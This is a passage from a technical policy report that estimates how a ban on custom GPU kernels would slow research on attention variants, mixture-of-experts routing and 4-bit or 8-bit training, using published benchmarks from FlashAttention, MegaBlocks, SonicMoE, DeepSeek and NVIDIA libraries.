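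The standard compiler sends matrix multiplications to a prewritten template or to a library such as cuBLAS, and can fuse only simple elementwise operations with them. Flashlight treats a matrix multiplication as a loop that adds up products, which the compiler can fuse like any other sum. It can also run part of a parallel loop in sequence, so that the softmax uses each block of scores as soon as it is ready and the full table never reaches HBM. Finally, it has an algebraic rule for sums that depend on a maximum. Since exp(a − b) = exp(a) ÷ exp(b), the compiler can correct a running sum whenever the maximum changes, so nobody has to write the running softmax by hand.

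Flashlight was faster than the standard compiler on two designs that do not fit FlexAttention's template (You et al.). Differential attention computes two sets of attention and subtracts a fraction of one from the other. The Evoformer, part of the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, has an extra sequence dimension and adds two tables of biases to the attention scores. With Flashlight, Evoformer attention ran at least five times as fast as with the standard compiler. AlphaFold 2 as a whole ran only 6% to 9% faster, which suggests that this kind of attention had accounted for about a tenth of its running time.

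Fusion also let some models run that otherwise could not. In tests of two variants of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100, ordinary PyTorch and the standard compiler ran out of memory, while Flashlight and FlexAttention did not.

| Change to attention | FlexAttention | Flashlight |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window or document mask | Yes, and skips empty blocks | Yes, but computes every block |
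| Distance penalty or capped scores | Yes | Yes |
| Differential attention | Not as one kernel | Yes |
| Evoformer attention | No | Yes |

Differential attention would be easier to keep under a ban than the table suggests. Its output is one ordinary attention result minus a multiple of another, so a lab could call a standard fused kernel twice and subtract. This would be slower than a single custom kernel, but it would avoid both custom code and storing the matrix of attention scores. Some other designs that a template excludes will have similar workarounds.

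Flashlight (You et al.) is weaker evidence for training than for inference, because it tests only inference, on chips no newer than the H100, and lists training as future work. FlashInfer's hand-tuned CUDA kernels were faster than both compilers in almost every test except those with a distance penalty. The gap may well be larger on Blackwell, since Flashlight generates Triton code and FlexAttention's Triton template fell far behind there. The tests do show that a compiler can derive FlashAttention's central trick from ordinary code, a task that once seemed to require a person.

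### State-space layers and learned sparsity

Some alternatives to attention have no table of scores for a compiler to fuse. Mamba, a state-space layer that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, passes information along the sequence in a small running state. In simplified form, each channel (one of the numbers that represent a token) follows two equations:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ is the state, which usually holds 16 numbers, and yₜ is the output. The factors aₜ, bₜ and cₜ depend on the token, so the layer can retain information from some tokens and discard it from others. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the sequence length, whereas for full attention it grows with the square of the length.

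Written in ordinary PyTorch operations, a parallel version of this calculation stores every state in HBM, or 16 numbers for each number in the input. Mamba's custom kernel keeps the states on the chip, writes out only the results and recomputes the states in the backward pass. Gu and Dao found the kernel 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard PyTorch version on long sequences. FlexAttention does not apply, because the layer has no softmax and no scores to modify.

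This line of research might have survived a ban. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu published in 2024, restricts the factor aₜ so that most of the computation can be done as matrix multiplications, which vendor libraries handle well. But they reached that design after the first version had shown that such layers were competitive with attention. A lab whose only version ran 20 times slower might have given up earlier.

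Native Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek published in 2025, learns which tokens to attend to. Each token attends to compressed summaries of the earlier text, a window of recent tokens, and a small selection of blocks that score highly for that token. DeepSeek's main configuration selects 16 blocks of 64 tokens each. The model trains with this selection in place, so researchers need a fast backward pass as well as a fast forward pass.

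FlexAttention could express the selection as a mask, but the kernel would save little time. Its Blackwell template can skip a block only if none of 256 neighbouring queries selects it. A sequence of 32,768 tokens has 512 blocks. If each of the 256 queries selected 16 blocks independently, together they would select practically all 512. Real neighbours' selections overlap much more than that, but the kernel would still process many blocks that most of its queries had not selected.

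Standard operations could instead copy the selected keys and values into a separate array for each query. With 128-number vectors and 32,768 tokens, the copies would take about 17 gigabytes for each set of keys and values, bringing back the memory traffic that fusion was meant to remove.

Several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they select the same blocks. DeepSeek's kernel loads those heads together for a single token and fetches only the blocks they need. DeepSeek reported that, at about 64,000 tokens, the kernel ran up to 9 times as fast as a Triton version of FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and up to 6 times as fast in the backward pass. Part of the gain comes from doing less arithmetic, but that reduction would not have saved much time without a suitable kernel. DeepSeek wrote the kernel in Triton, so it would be allowed under a rule that permits approved kernel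 languages but not under a full ban.

### Attention research under a full ban

A full ban that allowed FlexAttention's templates would spare most research that keeps the softmax and changes the scores or the mask, such as work on sliding windows, document masks, distance penalties, capped scores and their combinations. With the FlashAttention-4 template, most of this work could continue at competitive speeds. If the ban also covered handwritten templates, researchers would depend on compilers like Flashlight, which nobody has yet shown to be useful for training.

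The ban would most harm research on 4-bit attention and on new ways to move information between tokens, such as new recurrent layers and fine-grained learned sparsity. These are also among the ideas that could most reduce the resources needed to process long sequences. Compilers may eventually support such designs, but someone usually has to show first that they are worth supporting. For Mamba and Native Sparse Attention, that required custom kernels.

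## Routing tokens in mixture-of-experts models

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network follows attention and processes every token separately. Many of the largest models replace this network with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks, and send each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the number of tokens differs between experts and constantly changes. Vendor libraries and PyTorch can now handle the resulting matrix multiplications of uneven sizes, so a ban on custom kernels would mainly remove the speed gained by fusing these multiplications with the steps around them.

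### The router and the experts

A small learned matrix, the router, gives each token one score per expert. The token goes to the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ · fᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector of d numbers, fᵢ is expert i, and gᵢ is its score, usually rescaled so the chosen experts' scores add to one. Inside an expert, one matrix multiplication turns the d numbers into 2n, an activation function such as SwiGLU combines those into n, and a second matrix multiplication turns the n numbers back into d.

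The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a family of open-weight models, has 384 routed experts in each layer. Each token uses six of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. As a result, only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, are used for any one token.

### Dropping and padding

A batch always produces the same number of assignments (tokens times k), but the number each expert will receive is not known in advance. Standard batched multiplication needs all its matrices to have the same shape. Compiling a program for the exact split would not help, because the split changes in every layer at every step. Each new shape would need another compilation and, under the SL5 draft, another signature.

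Early systems therefore gave each expert a fixed number of slots:

capacity = capacity factor × assignments ÷ experts

Suppose a router distributes 1,024 assignments among four experts, which receive 500, 300, 150 and 74. A capacity factor of 1 gives each expert 256 slots. The first two experts overflow, so the layer drops 288 assignments, or 28%, while the other two have 288 empty slots between them. Giving each expert 500 slots would avoid dropping any assignments, but 976 of the layer's 2,000 slots, or 49%, would be empty.

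A dropped token skips the expert and continues to the next layer through the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of dropping tokens in *MegaBlocks*. They replaced the feed-forward layers of a 125-million-parameter model with 64 experts, sent each token to one expert, and trained on 10 billion tokens. The experts reduced validation loss by 0.15 with a capacity factor of 1 and by 0.26 when no tokens were dropped. Using padding to avoid dropping tokens more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers.

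Expert-choice routing also produces equal groups, because each expert picks a fixed number of tokens. This works well with fixed shapes, but an expert's choice can depend on later tokens, which a model does not have when it generates text. Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested it in *SonicMoE* on a 1.8-billion-parameter model with 256 experts. Validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.8 with expert choice and 13.1 with ordinary routing. Fine-tuning an ordinary router afterwards lowered the expert-choice perplexity only to 15.0.

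### Grouped and block-sparse kernels

A grouped kernel lets each expert receive a different number of tokens. The program sorts the token assignments by expert into one long array and passes the kernel a short list of where each expert's rows begin. The array has the same shape at every step, so the compiler can treat the boundaries as ordinary data. A single launch then processes the rows for all the experts, dividing each expert's group into blocks of, for example, 128 rows.

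A block-sparse kernel reaches the same result by treating the experts as one very large matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each hidden unit of every expert. Each token needs only the columns of its own expert, so the kernel computes the blocks that contain needed values and skips the rest.

| Method | Rows computed | Empty rows | Assignments dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 256 | 1,024 | 288 (28%) | 288 (28%) |
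| Capacity of 500 | 2,000 | 976 (49%) | 0 |
| Grouped or block-sparse, 128-row blocks | 1,280 | 256 (20%) | 0 |

The remaining waste comes from the last block of each group, so the wasted share falls as groups get larger. With ten times as many tokens at every expert, 2.4% of the rows would be empty.

When Gale and colleagues built MegaBlocks, no suitable kernel existed. NVIDIA's sparse-matrix library, cuSPARSE, required the same number of nonzero values in every row. A Triton library accepted uneven patterns, but it prepared lookup tables for each one and was designed for patterns that stayed the same. The team wrote its own kernels by extending CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source collection of building blocks for matrix multiplication.

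On eight A100 GPUs, MegaBlocks trained models 1.38 to 4.35 times as fast as Tutel, a Microsoft library that padded each expert's group of tokens to avoid dropping any. Much of the largest speedup came from using less memory, because padding forced Tutel to use batches one-eighth the size. When Tutel dropped tokens and used the best capacity factor, Gale and colleagues estimated that MegaBlocks reached the same loss 1.18 to 1.38 times as fast. On evenly divided work, MegaBlocks' kernels ran at 98.6% of the speed of cuBLAS. A full ban in 2022 would therefore have left labs with either worse models or considerably longer training times.

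### Memory traffic with many small experts

Model designers have since moved towards smaller experts and more of them, because scaling studies predict better quality for the same arithmetic. This makes an efficient kernel harder to write. For an expert that receives Tₑ tokens, Guo and colleagues derive the forward pass's arithmetic intensity, leaving out the writing of one intermediate array:

operations per byte = 3 ÷ (2/d + 2/n + 3/Tₑ)

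The four designs below do the same arithmetic per token. The figures are for d = 4,096 and a batch of 16,384 tokens divided evenly among the experts.

| Experts used / total | Expert width (n) | Tokens per expert | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 64 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 683 |
| 16 / 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 410 |
| 4 / 512 | 2,048 | 128 | 120 |
| 16 / 2,048 | 512 | 128 | 108 |

The last two designs fall well below the H100's threshold of nearly 300, so memory traffic limits them.

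Smaller experts can also increase training memory. If the program stores a separate copy of each token for every expert that uses it, the copies take 0.5 gigabytes per layer with four experts per token and 2.1 gigabytes with 16. SonicMoE, a set of kernels that Guo and colleagues wrote mainly in CuTe DSL, avoids storing these copies by collecting the scattered tokens as it loads them into on-chip memory.

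SonicMoE also avoids keeping each expert's output, Y, for the backward pass. The gradient of a router score is normally the dot product of Y with dO, the gradient of the layer's output. Since Y is the activation A times the expert's second matrix W₂, the same number can be written another way:

dO · Y = (dO W₂ᵀ) · A

The backward pass computes dO W₂ᵀ anyway, and it can recompute A from the stored input to the activation function. A researcher could write this rearrangement in ordinary PyTorch, so a ban on custom kernels would not prevent it. The custom kernel has the advantage of doing the extra work while the numbers are still on the chip.

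On H100s, SonicMoE used 45% less activation memory per layer than ScatterMoE, an earlier set of kernels, for a 7-billion-parameter model with small experts. In full training runs, 64 GPUs with SonicMoE processed 213 billion tokens a day, while 96 GPUs with ScatterMoE processed 225 billion, so SonicMoE processed 1.42 times as many tokens per GPU. In a test of one layer the size of those in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, SonicMoE ran on a single H100, while ScatterMoE and three other baselines failed with memory or indexing errors.

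The gain was smaller on Blackwell B300s, where Guo and colleagues compared SonicMoE with kernels they built around DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's matrix library. SonicMoE's throughput was 25% higher in the forward pass and 15% higher in the backward pass, so a full layer would take roughly 18% longer with the DeepGEMM version. All of these baselines are custom kernels, so the figures measure the benefit of better fusion but not the full effect of a ban.

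### Grouped multiplication in standard software

PyTorch now has a built-in grouped matrix multiplication. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grouped_mm*, the operation accepts a different number of tokens for each expert, but the experts' matrices must have the same shape and the inputs must currently be in a 16-bit format. JAX has a similar operation, ragged_dot. Together AI's *Expert Kernels*, the documentation for a training library, describes PyTorch's version as "slightly slower" than a Triton kernel on Hopper chips. PyTorch's version works fully with PyTorch's compiler, unlike the library's custom CUDA option.

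Without a grouped kernel, a lab would have to loop over the experts and multiply their matrices one at a time. PyTorch's *Accelerating MoE’s with a Triton Persistent Cache-Aware Grouped GEMM Kernel* (2025) reports that a Triton kernel was up to 2.62 times as fast as such a loop on H100s. If the built-in operation is only slightly slower than the Triton kernel, it recovers most of that gain.

NVIDIA supplies several versions:

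| Software | Support | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | 8-bit and 16-bit inputs, with a separate shape for each group | Experimental, for Blackwell-class chips, with no fused activation |
| cuDNN | Collects or returns scattered tokens and can fuse SwiGLU in the forward pass | The backward operation covers only weight gradients, in 16-bit formats and without fusion |
| Open-source kernels published with cuDNN | Fuse particular activation functions in both passes | The basic 16-bit kernel is experimental, for Blackwell or newer, and needs groups in multiples of 256 rows |

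These features are recent. cuDNN added the forward operation in version 9.18, SwiGLU fusion in 9.21 and the backward operation in 9.22, according to NVIDIA's *MoE Grouped Matmul*. NVIDIA reports that the cuBLAS version runs up to four times as fast as launching the multiplications separately in parallel streams. According to NVIDIA's *Grouped GEMM (SM100 BF16)*, the basic open-source kernel enters a compiled JAX program as a custom call, as cuBLAS and cuDNN do, so a ban on all custom calls would block it too.

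Vendor kernels can also contain numerical errors. When cuBLAS computes an expert's weight gradient, the inner dimension of the multiplication is the number of tokens the expert received. If the expert received none, its gradient should be zero. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2* lists a bug, present since version 13.1, that made cuBLAS ignore groups whose inner dimension was zero. The output could then keep old values from memory, and an idle expert could receive an incorrect update.

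### The gap for a whole expert layer

The best available comparison is by Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026) in *Mixture-of-Kittens*, and it covers the whole layer, including the transfer of tokens between chips. They present a custom kernel that fuses these transfers with the experts' computation. They tested it on GB300 racks, each of which connects 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, using layer shapes from four open-weight models. One baseline used ordinary PyTorch and NCCL, which is close to what a full ban would allow.

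With experts spread over 16 GPUs and 1,024 or 2,048 tokens on each, this plain version beat every other baseline, including those with specialized communication kernels. It still took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as Mixture-of-Kittens for the forward and backward passes together. If the expert layers took half of a training step with the custom kernel, switching to the plain version would make the step 13% to 53% longer, so a 90-day run would take 102 to 138 days. The estimate for standard attention with vendor kernels was only about 6%.

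Better vendor software could probably close part of this gap. At 1,024 tokens per GPU, the plain version's forward pass took about 2.3 milliseconds for all four models, although the largest layer does more than three times as much arithmetic as the smallest, which suggests that most of the time is fixed overhead. Sul and colleagues found that the host processors in these racks took 1.5 to 3 times as long to start common PyTorch operations as those in a conventional NVIDIA server. A program that waits for the host to read each expert's token count and reserve memory incurs this delay repeatedly. NVIDIA's newer cuBLAS operation avoids that wait by reading the counts on the GPU.

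Reserving enough memory for every possible split would also avoid the wait, but could take far too much space. For example, 64 GPUs running Kimi K2.7, one of the four models, might each hold six experts and process 2,048 tokens. Each GPU would receive 16,384 assignments on average, but one could receive up to 786,432 if every token were routed to all six of that GPU's experts. Mixture-of-Kittens instead reuses a fixed buffer while the kernel runs, which added 1.7% to the layer's time on average.

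Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, already uses the Mixture-of-Kittens kernel in production. On 512 GPUs, the kernel increased training throughput by 41%, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU. Cursor's earlier system also used custom kernels, so this gain came from replacing one custom design with another. NVIDIA has since built Mixture-of-Kittens into its NeMo AutoModel software. Whether a ban would allow the kernel could therefore depend on whether "vendor library" includes outside code that NVIDIA has adopted.

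### Custom kernels in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek wrote its own kernels partly for speed. *DeepSeek-V4* describes MegaMoE, a CUDA kernel that fuses the expert layer with its communication and runs 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as separate kernels on general inference workloads. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS throughout with DeepGEMM because it wanted a token's result to be bit-for-bit identical wherever the token sat in a batch, which cuBLAS cannot guarantee.

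The backward pass through the experts had a similar problem. Several GPUs could write into the same buffer in a different order each time, and the rounding of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition. DeepSeek fixed the order and gave each GPU a separate part of the buffer so that repeated runs would match exactly, which makes errors easier to trace. A full ban would take away this guarantee and some speed, unless vendors offered equivalent kernels.

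By contrast, the ban would still allow most of DeepSeek's new routing rules. The V4 models use a different function to compute scores, and their first three expert layers assign tokens with a fixed hash of the token's identity. The router adjusts a bias for each expert to balance the load, and a small extra loss discourages extreme imbalance within a sequence. All of these rules produce a list of experts and weights for each token, which an existing grouped kernel can use.

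### Routing ideas that depend on the kernel

Some routing research depends more closely on the kernel. Guo and colleagues propose token rounding, which rounds the size of each expert's group of tokens to the nearest multiple of the kernel's block size. In the four-expert example, the groups of 500, 300, 150 and 74 become 512, 256, 128 and 128. This removes 66 assignments and adds 66 others, so the kernel computes eight blocks instead of ten.

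Token rounding sped up the expert computation on an H100 by 16% with 256 experts, four of them active per token. In a separate test with 256 experts, perplexity was almost unchanged, at 13.10 compared with 13.12. Standard operations can do the sorting and rounding, so a ban would still allow token rounding. But quality held up reliably only when experts received an average of at least two blocks of tokens. With NVIDIA's 256-row groups, that would mean an average of at least 512 tokens per expert, which rules out some of the sparse designs that most need rounding.

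Researchers could also still use new activation functions. NVIDIA adds fused versions a few at a time. Its *v1.21.0 release* introduced kernels for gated activations, and its *v1.23.0 release* added squared ReLU. A researcher could run a different function as a separate compiled kernel. At an H100's peak rates, the extra memory traffic would add only about 5% to the forward-pass time of an expert layer with d = 4,096. PyTorch's grouped operation makes experts of different widths harder to support, but the cuBLAS version accepts a separate shape for each expert.

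Research on many small experts would suffer more, because each step outside the fused kernel adds memory traffic, which already limits the layer's speed. In tests of a 120-billion-parameter design on B300s, SonicMoE's forward-pass lead over the DeepGEMM version grew from 11.6% to 19.6% as the experts narrowed to a quarter of their width. Under a full ban, comparisons by chip-hours would therefore tend to favor fewer, larger experts.

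## Low-precision training kernels

Low-precision training speeds up arithmetic by storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The matrix units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and 4-bit numbers four times as fast. In 2024, DeepSeek wrote its own kernels to train a large model in 8 bits. NVIDIA's libraries now support 8-bit and 4-bit training for most of a model, so a ban on custom kernels would mainly affect low-precision attention and research on new number formats.

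### Number formats and shared scales

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its approximate size, and a fraction that specifies its value more precisely. A common 8-bit format, E4M3, has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. Another, E5M2, has one more exponent bit and one fewer fraction bit, which gives it a wider range but less precision. NVIDIA's 4-bit numbers have two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so they can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

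To fit numbers into so few values, software divides them by a scale and rounds the results, a step called quantization. Multiplying by the scale later recovers approximate values. If a whole array has one scale, a single very large number can make most of the others round to zero. Block scaling limits this effect by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, and the whole array also has a 32-bit scale. In MXFP4, an open standard, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two.

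*Attn-QAT* (Zhang, Noto and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4-bit attention, sets the scale to the largest magnitude in the block divided by 6, so that this magnitude becomes 6, the largest 4-bit value. The table shows this rule applied to a block of six numbers, then to the same block with an outlier at the end.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Block without an outlier** | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | −2.6 | 3 |
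| Divided by the scale, 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 | −5.2 | 6 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 4 | −6 | 6 |
| Recovered | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| **Block with an outlier** | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | −2.6 | 30 |
| Divided by the scale, 5 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.52 | 6 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Recovered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 30 |

Without the outlier, no number changes by more than 0.4. With it, three of the six numbers disappear.

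Rounding to the nearest value would erase small gradients at every step. Developers therefore often round gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. For example, 0.06 becomes 0.5 in 12% of cases and 0 in the rest.

### Why the scaling has to be fused

Handling the scales can take longer than the smaller numbers save. To multiply a row by a column, a chip adds up the products of their entries. If block b of the row has scale s_b and the matching block of the column has scale t_b, the result is:

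y = Σ s_b t_b × (sum of the products of the stored numbers in block b)

The scales change from block to block, so the kernel has to apply them to each partial sum before adding it to the total. An ordinary multiplication routine can't be used for this because it returns only the total.

A lab without a suitable kernel could run a separate multiplication for each block and add up the results. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and blocks of 128, that takes 32 multiplications, each producing a full matrix of partial sums. Writing these matrices to HBM as 32-bit numbers and reading them back moves 4.3 gigabytes, which takes about 1.3 milliseconds on an H100. The 8-bit arithmetic takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate.

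Quantization also adds memory traffic if it runs as a separate kernel. These are the bytes moved for each activation, one of the numbers that pass from layer to layer, leaving out the scales:

| | Previous operation writes | Quantization kernel reads and writes | Multiplication reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training | 2 | none | 2 | 4 |
| 8-bit, separate quantization | 2 | 2 + 1 | 1 | 6 |
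| 8-bit, fused quantization | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |

A compiler can often generate the fused version in the last row, because rounding and finding a block's maximum are standard operations. Applying scales inside the multiplication is harder, because compilers usually take the multiplication kernel from a library or a template.

In attention, quantizing in separate kernels can cancel the speedup from low precision. *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) presents low-precision attention kernels for training on Blackwell. Its fused 8-bit quantization takes one kernel launch and 261 microseconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 17 launches and 789 microseconds when unfused. With fusion, the forward and backward passes take 0.89 milliseconds in total, compared with 1.08 milliseconds for 16-bit FlashAttention-4. Without fusion, the extra 528 microseconds would bring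 the 8-bit total to about 1.42 milliseconds, slower than the 16-bit kernel.

### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit kernels

DeepSeek faced both problems when it trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on NVIDIA's H800 chips. Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library for training language models, already supported 8-bit training. But according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had used 8-bit training before.

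According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 activations of a token and every 128 × 128 block of weights, which standard 8-bit multiplication did not support. The H800's matrix units also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products. In a test on random matrices with an inner dimension of 4,096, the largest error was nearly 2%.

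DeepSeek's custom kernel solved both problems. After every 128 products, it moved the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, multiplied it by the scales and added it to a 32-bit total. While one group of threads did this, another kept the matrix units busy. DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

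*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed custom kernels if earlier 8-bit methods had been stable enough to save money. The paper infers this from DeepSeek's choice to use them, since nobody trained the same model with NVIDIA's recipe for comparison. Still, a full ban in 2024 would have left DeepSeek with 16-bit training or a coarser 8-bit method that it considered too sensitive to outliers.

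DeepSeek released its matrix multiplication kernel as DeepGEMM and asked chip makers to build block scaling and more precise addition into their hardware. Blackwell's matrix units now apply block scales as they add up products. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) reports that, in tests, the outputs of Blackwell's 4-bit multiplication matched those of a numerical model with 32-bit partial sums.

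### 4-bit training with vendor libraries

Transformer Engine now includes a recipe for training in NVFP4. It covers the multiplications by weights in the forward and backward passes, and uses four techniques to limit rounding errors:

- It rotates some of the inputs to spread outliers over several numbers. For example, a rotation can turn the pair 30 and 2 into 22.6 and 19.8. Rotating both inputs of a multiplication in the same way leaves the exact result unchanged.
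- It shares scales across 16 × 16 tiles of weights, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
- It rounds gradients at random, as described above.
- It keeps the last layers of the model in 16 bits.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's large models, provides the best evidence that 4-bit training with cuBLAS kernels works at scale. NVIDIA used Transformer Engine's cuBLAS kernels and kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. After 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, it copied the model and trained each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'.

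The speedup for a whole run is much smaller than the fourfold gain in peak arithmetic. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports that training with the NVFP4 recipe was about 20% faster than in 16 bits. At that ratio, a 90-day NVFP4 run would take 108 days in 16 bits. A lab would keep this gain even under a rule that allowed only vendor libraries.

Newer methods could improve the recipe's accuracy. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined several, including a better choice of scale for each block and a random rounding method with smaller errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a trillion tokens each. Compared with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the combination reduced the loss gap with 16-bit training by 0.24 percentage points on the first model, to just under 1.2%, and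 by 0.36 points on the second, to just under 0.81%.

When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer, the 8-billion-parameter model's training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. However, the *Dory1.0-4B* run lasted about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without keeping its first or last layers in 16 bits. Whether a model needs those layers in 16 bits seems to depend on its design, so labs will probably have to keep testing recipes on new architectures.

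### Limits on 4-bit attention

These recipes leave attention itself in higher precision, partly because faster multiplication helps it less. Lower-precision inputs do not speed up the softmax exponentials, which are already a bottleneck on a B200. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, their kernel's forward pass ran at most 1.3 times as fast as 16-bit FlashAttention-4 on a B200, and up to 1.74 times as fast on a B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast. In both cases, the kernel multiplied queries and keys in 4 bits but softmax weights and values in 8 bits. On the B200, also quantizing the weights and values with block scales made the kernel slower than the 16-bit version.

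Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, traced a second limit to on-chip storage. Blackwell's matrix units write their results to a special memory with 512 columns. Two tables of scores and two partial outputs fill it, taking 128 columns each. The kernel saves space by writing softmax weights over scores it has already used, but it cannot put new scores there until the matrix units have finished with the weights. The B300 has no more of this memory than the B200. In a profile of an earlier version of the kernel, the matrix units were active only 18.8% of the time.

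Hu's measurements also show that a large gain in one kernel shrinks in a full training step. The forward result uses 4 bits throughout, while the training results combine 4-bit and 8-bit formats.

| Work timed | Speed relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|
| Forward pass without a mask | Up to 2.13 times |
| Core of the backward pass | 1.41 times |
| Backward pass, including preparation of the gradients | 0.99 times |
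| Attention and its weight multiplications, forward and backward | 1.25 times |
| Full update of an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.09 to 1.14 times |

Preparing 8-bit gradients cancelled the entire speedup in the backward pass. In a 100-billion-token run on 64 GPUs, the low-precision version processed tokens about 11% faster, but its held-out loss was 2.395, compared with 2.305 for the 16-bit version. That 4% gap is probably too large to justify the speedup, though 4-bit weight multiplications around the attention kernel also contributed to it. Every run that used MXFP4 for the softmax weights and values diverged, although short speed tests did not reveal the problem.

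Today's 4-bit attention kernels are not accurate enough to use in training, so a lab would lose little if a full ban blocked them. The ban would do more harm by blocking the research needed to improve their accuracy.

### How shared scales leak later tokens

Low-precision attention can also change what a model learns. During training, a language model predicts every token in a sequence at once, and a mask stops each position from attending to later tokens. When tokens share a scale, information about later tokens can still reach earlier positions through it.

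Suppose the six numbers in the quantization example come from the value vectors of six consecutive tokens, one from each. If the sixth number is 30 instead of 3, the first rounds to 0 instead of 0.25. Attention outputs at the first five positions then depend on the sixth token, even though the mask hides it. A model can learn to use this signal to predict the next token, but the signal is absent when the model generates text because the later tokens don't exist yet.

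Velikonivtsev and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training small models on Wikipedia text. These are the losses on held-out text, where lower is better:

| Training kernel | Tested with its own kernel | Tested with exact attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with a leak | 0.811 to 0.827 | 0.888 to 0.940 |
| 4-bit without the leak | not given | 0.862 |
| 16-bit | 0.852 | 0.852 |

A researcher who looked only at the middle column would conclude that the leaking kernel had improved the model.

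The size of the leak depends on how values are rounded. With 4-bit values that shared scales across tokens, changing a later token altered earlier outputs by up to 22%. In Hu's kernel with a mask, the change was 17%. With 8-bit values and power-of-two scales, a larger scale usually changes only the stored exponents, so the recovered values stay the same. NVIDIA's cuDNN kernel for MXFP8, the 8-bit counterpart of MXFP4, changed earlier outputs by less than 0.001% with its default settings. When the team rounded the kernel's scales down instead of up, the change rose to 11%.

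FLAMIA's default 8-bit kernel shares each scale among at most 32 consecutive tokens and rounds it up, which leaves only a small dependence among the tokens in each group. The backward pass also uses one factor for the whole sequence by default. Optional settings remove both dependencies, and the one for the backward pass adds 6% to 9% to the total attention time. With 4-bit values, the kernel gives each token its own scale only in the blocks of the score table that contain both visible and hidden tokens. At 32,768 tokens, this makes the forward pass 4% slower, while using separate scales everywhere would make it take 2.8 times as long.

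A ban based on who wrote a kernel would not reliably prevent this fault, because vendor kernels can leak too. It would also stop researchers from fixing a leak inside a kernel themselves.

FLAMIA's 8-bit kernels are also faster. The table gives the time in milliseconds for the forward and backward passes on a B200 when several documents share one long sequence.

| Documents in the sequence | FLAMIA, 8-bit | cuDNN, 8-bit | FlashAttention-4, 16-bit | cuDNN, 16-bit |
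|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4,096 tokens | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 64 of 1,024 tokens | 1.66 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 of 8,192 and 224 of 256 tokens | 1.80 | 3.03 | 2.52 | 6.71 |

Across all nine workloads, cuDNN's 8-bit kernel took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as FLAMIA's. If attention accounts for 20% of a training step, switching to cuDNN would lengthen the step by 2% to 14%. The cuDNN kernel uses one scale per array, so a lab that calculated the scale from the current batch would also risk a leak. A billion-parameter model trained with FLAMIA's 8-bit attention on 100 billion tokens had a training loss of 2.397, compared with 2.392 for 16-bit attention.

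### Experiments that would need simulation

Under a full ban, researchers could still change how numbers become NVFP4. A new rounding rule, rotation or choice of scale produces ordinary 4-bit numbers with ordinary scales, which NVIDIA's multiplication accepts. The compiler could generate the code that prepares them, although it might be slower than a handwritten kernel. Most of the improvements that Agrusa and colleagues tested seem to belong to this group. Other experiments change the multiplication itself:

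| Experiment | What a lab could do under a full ban |
|---|---|
| New scale format or block size | Round the numbers in software, then multiply them in 16 or 32 bits |
| Different precision for adding up products | Split each multiplication into blocks and store the partial sums |
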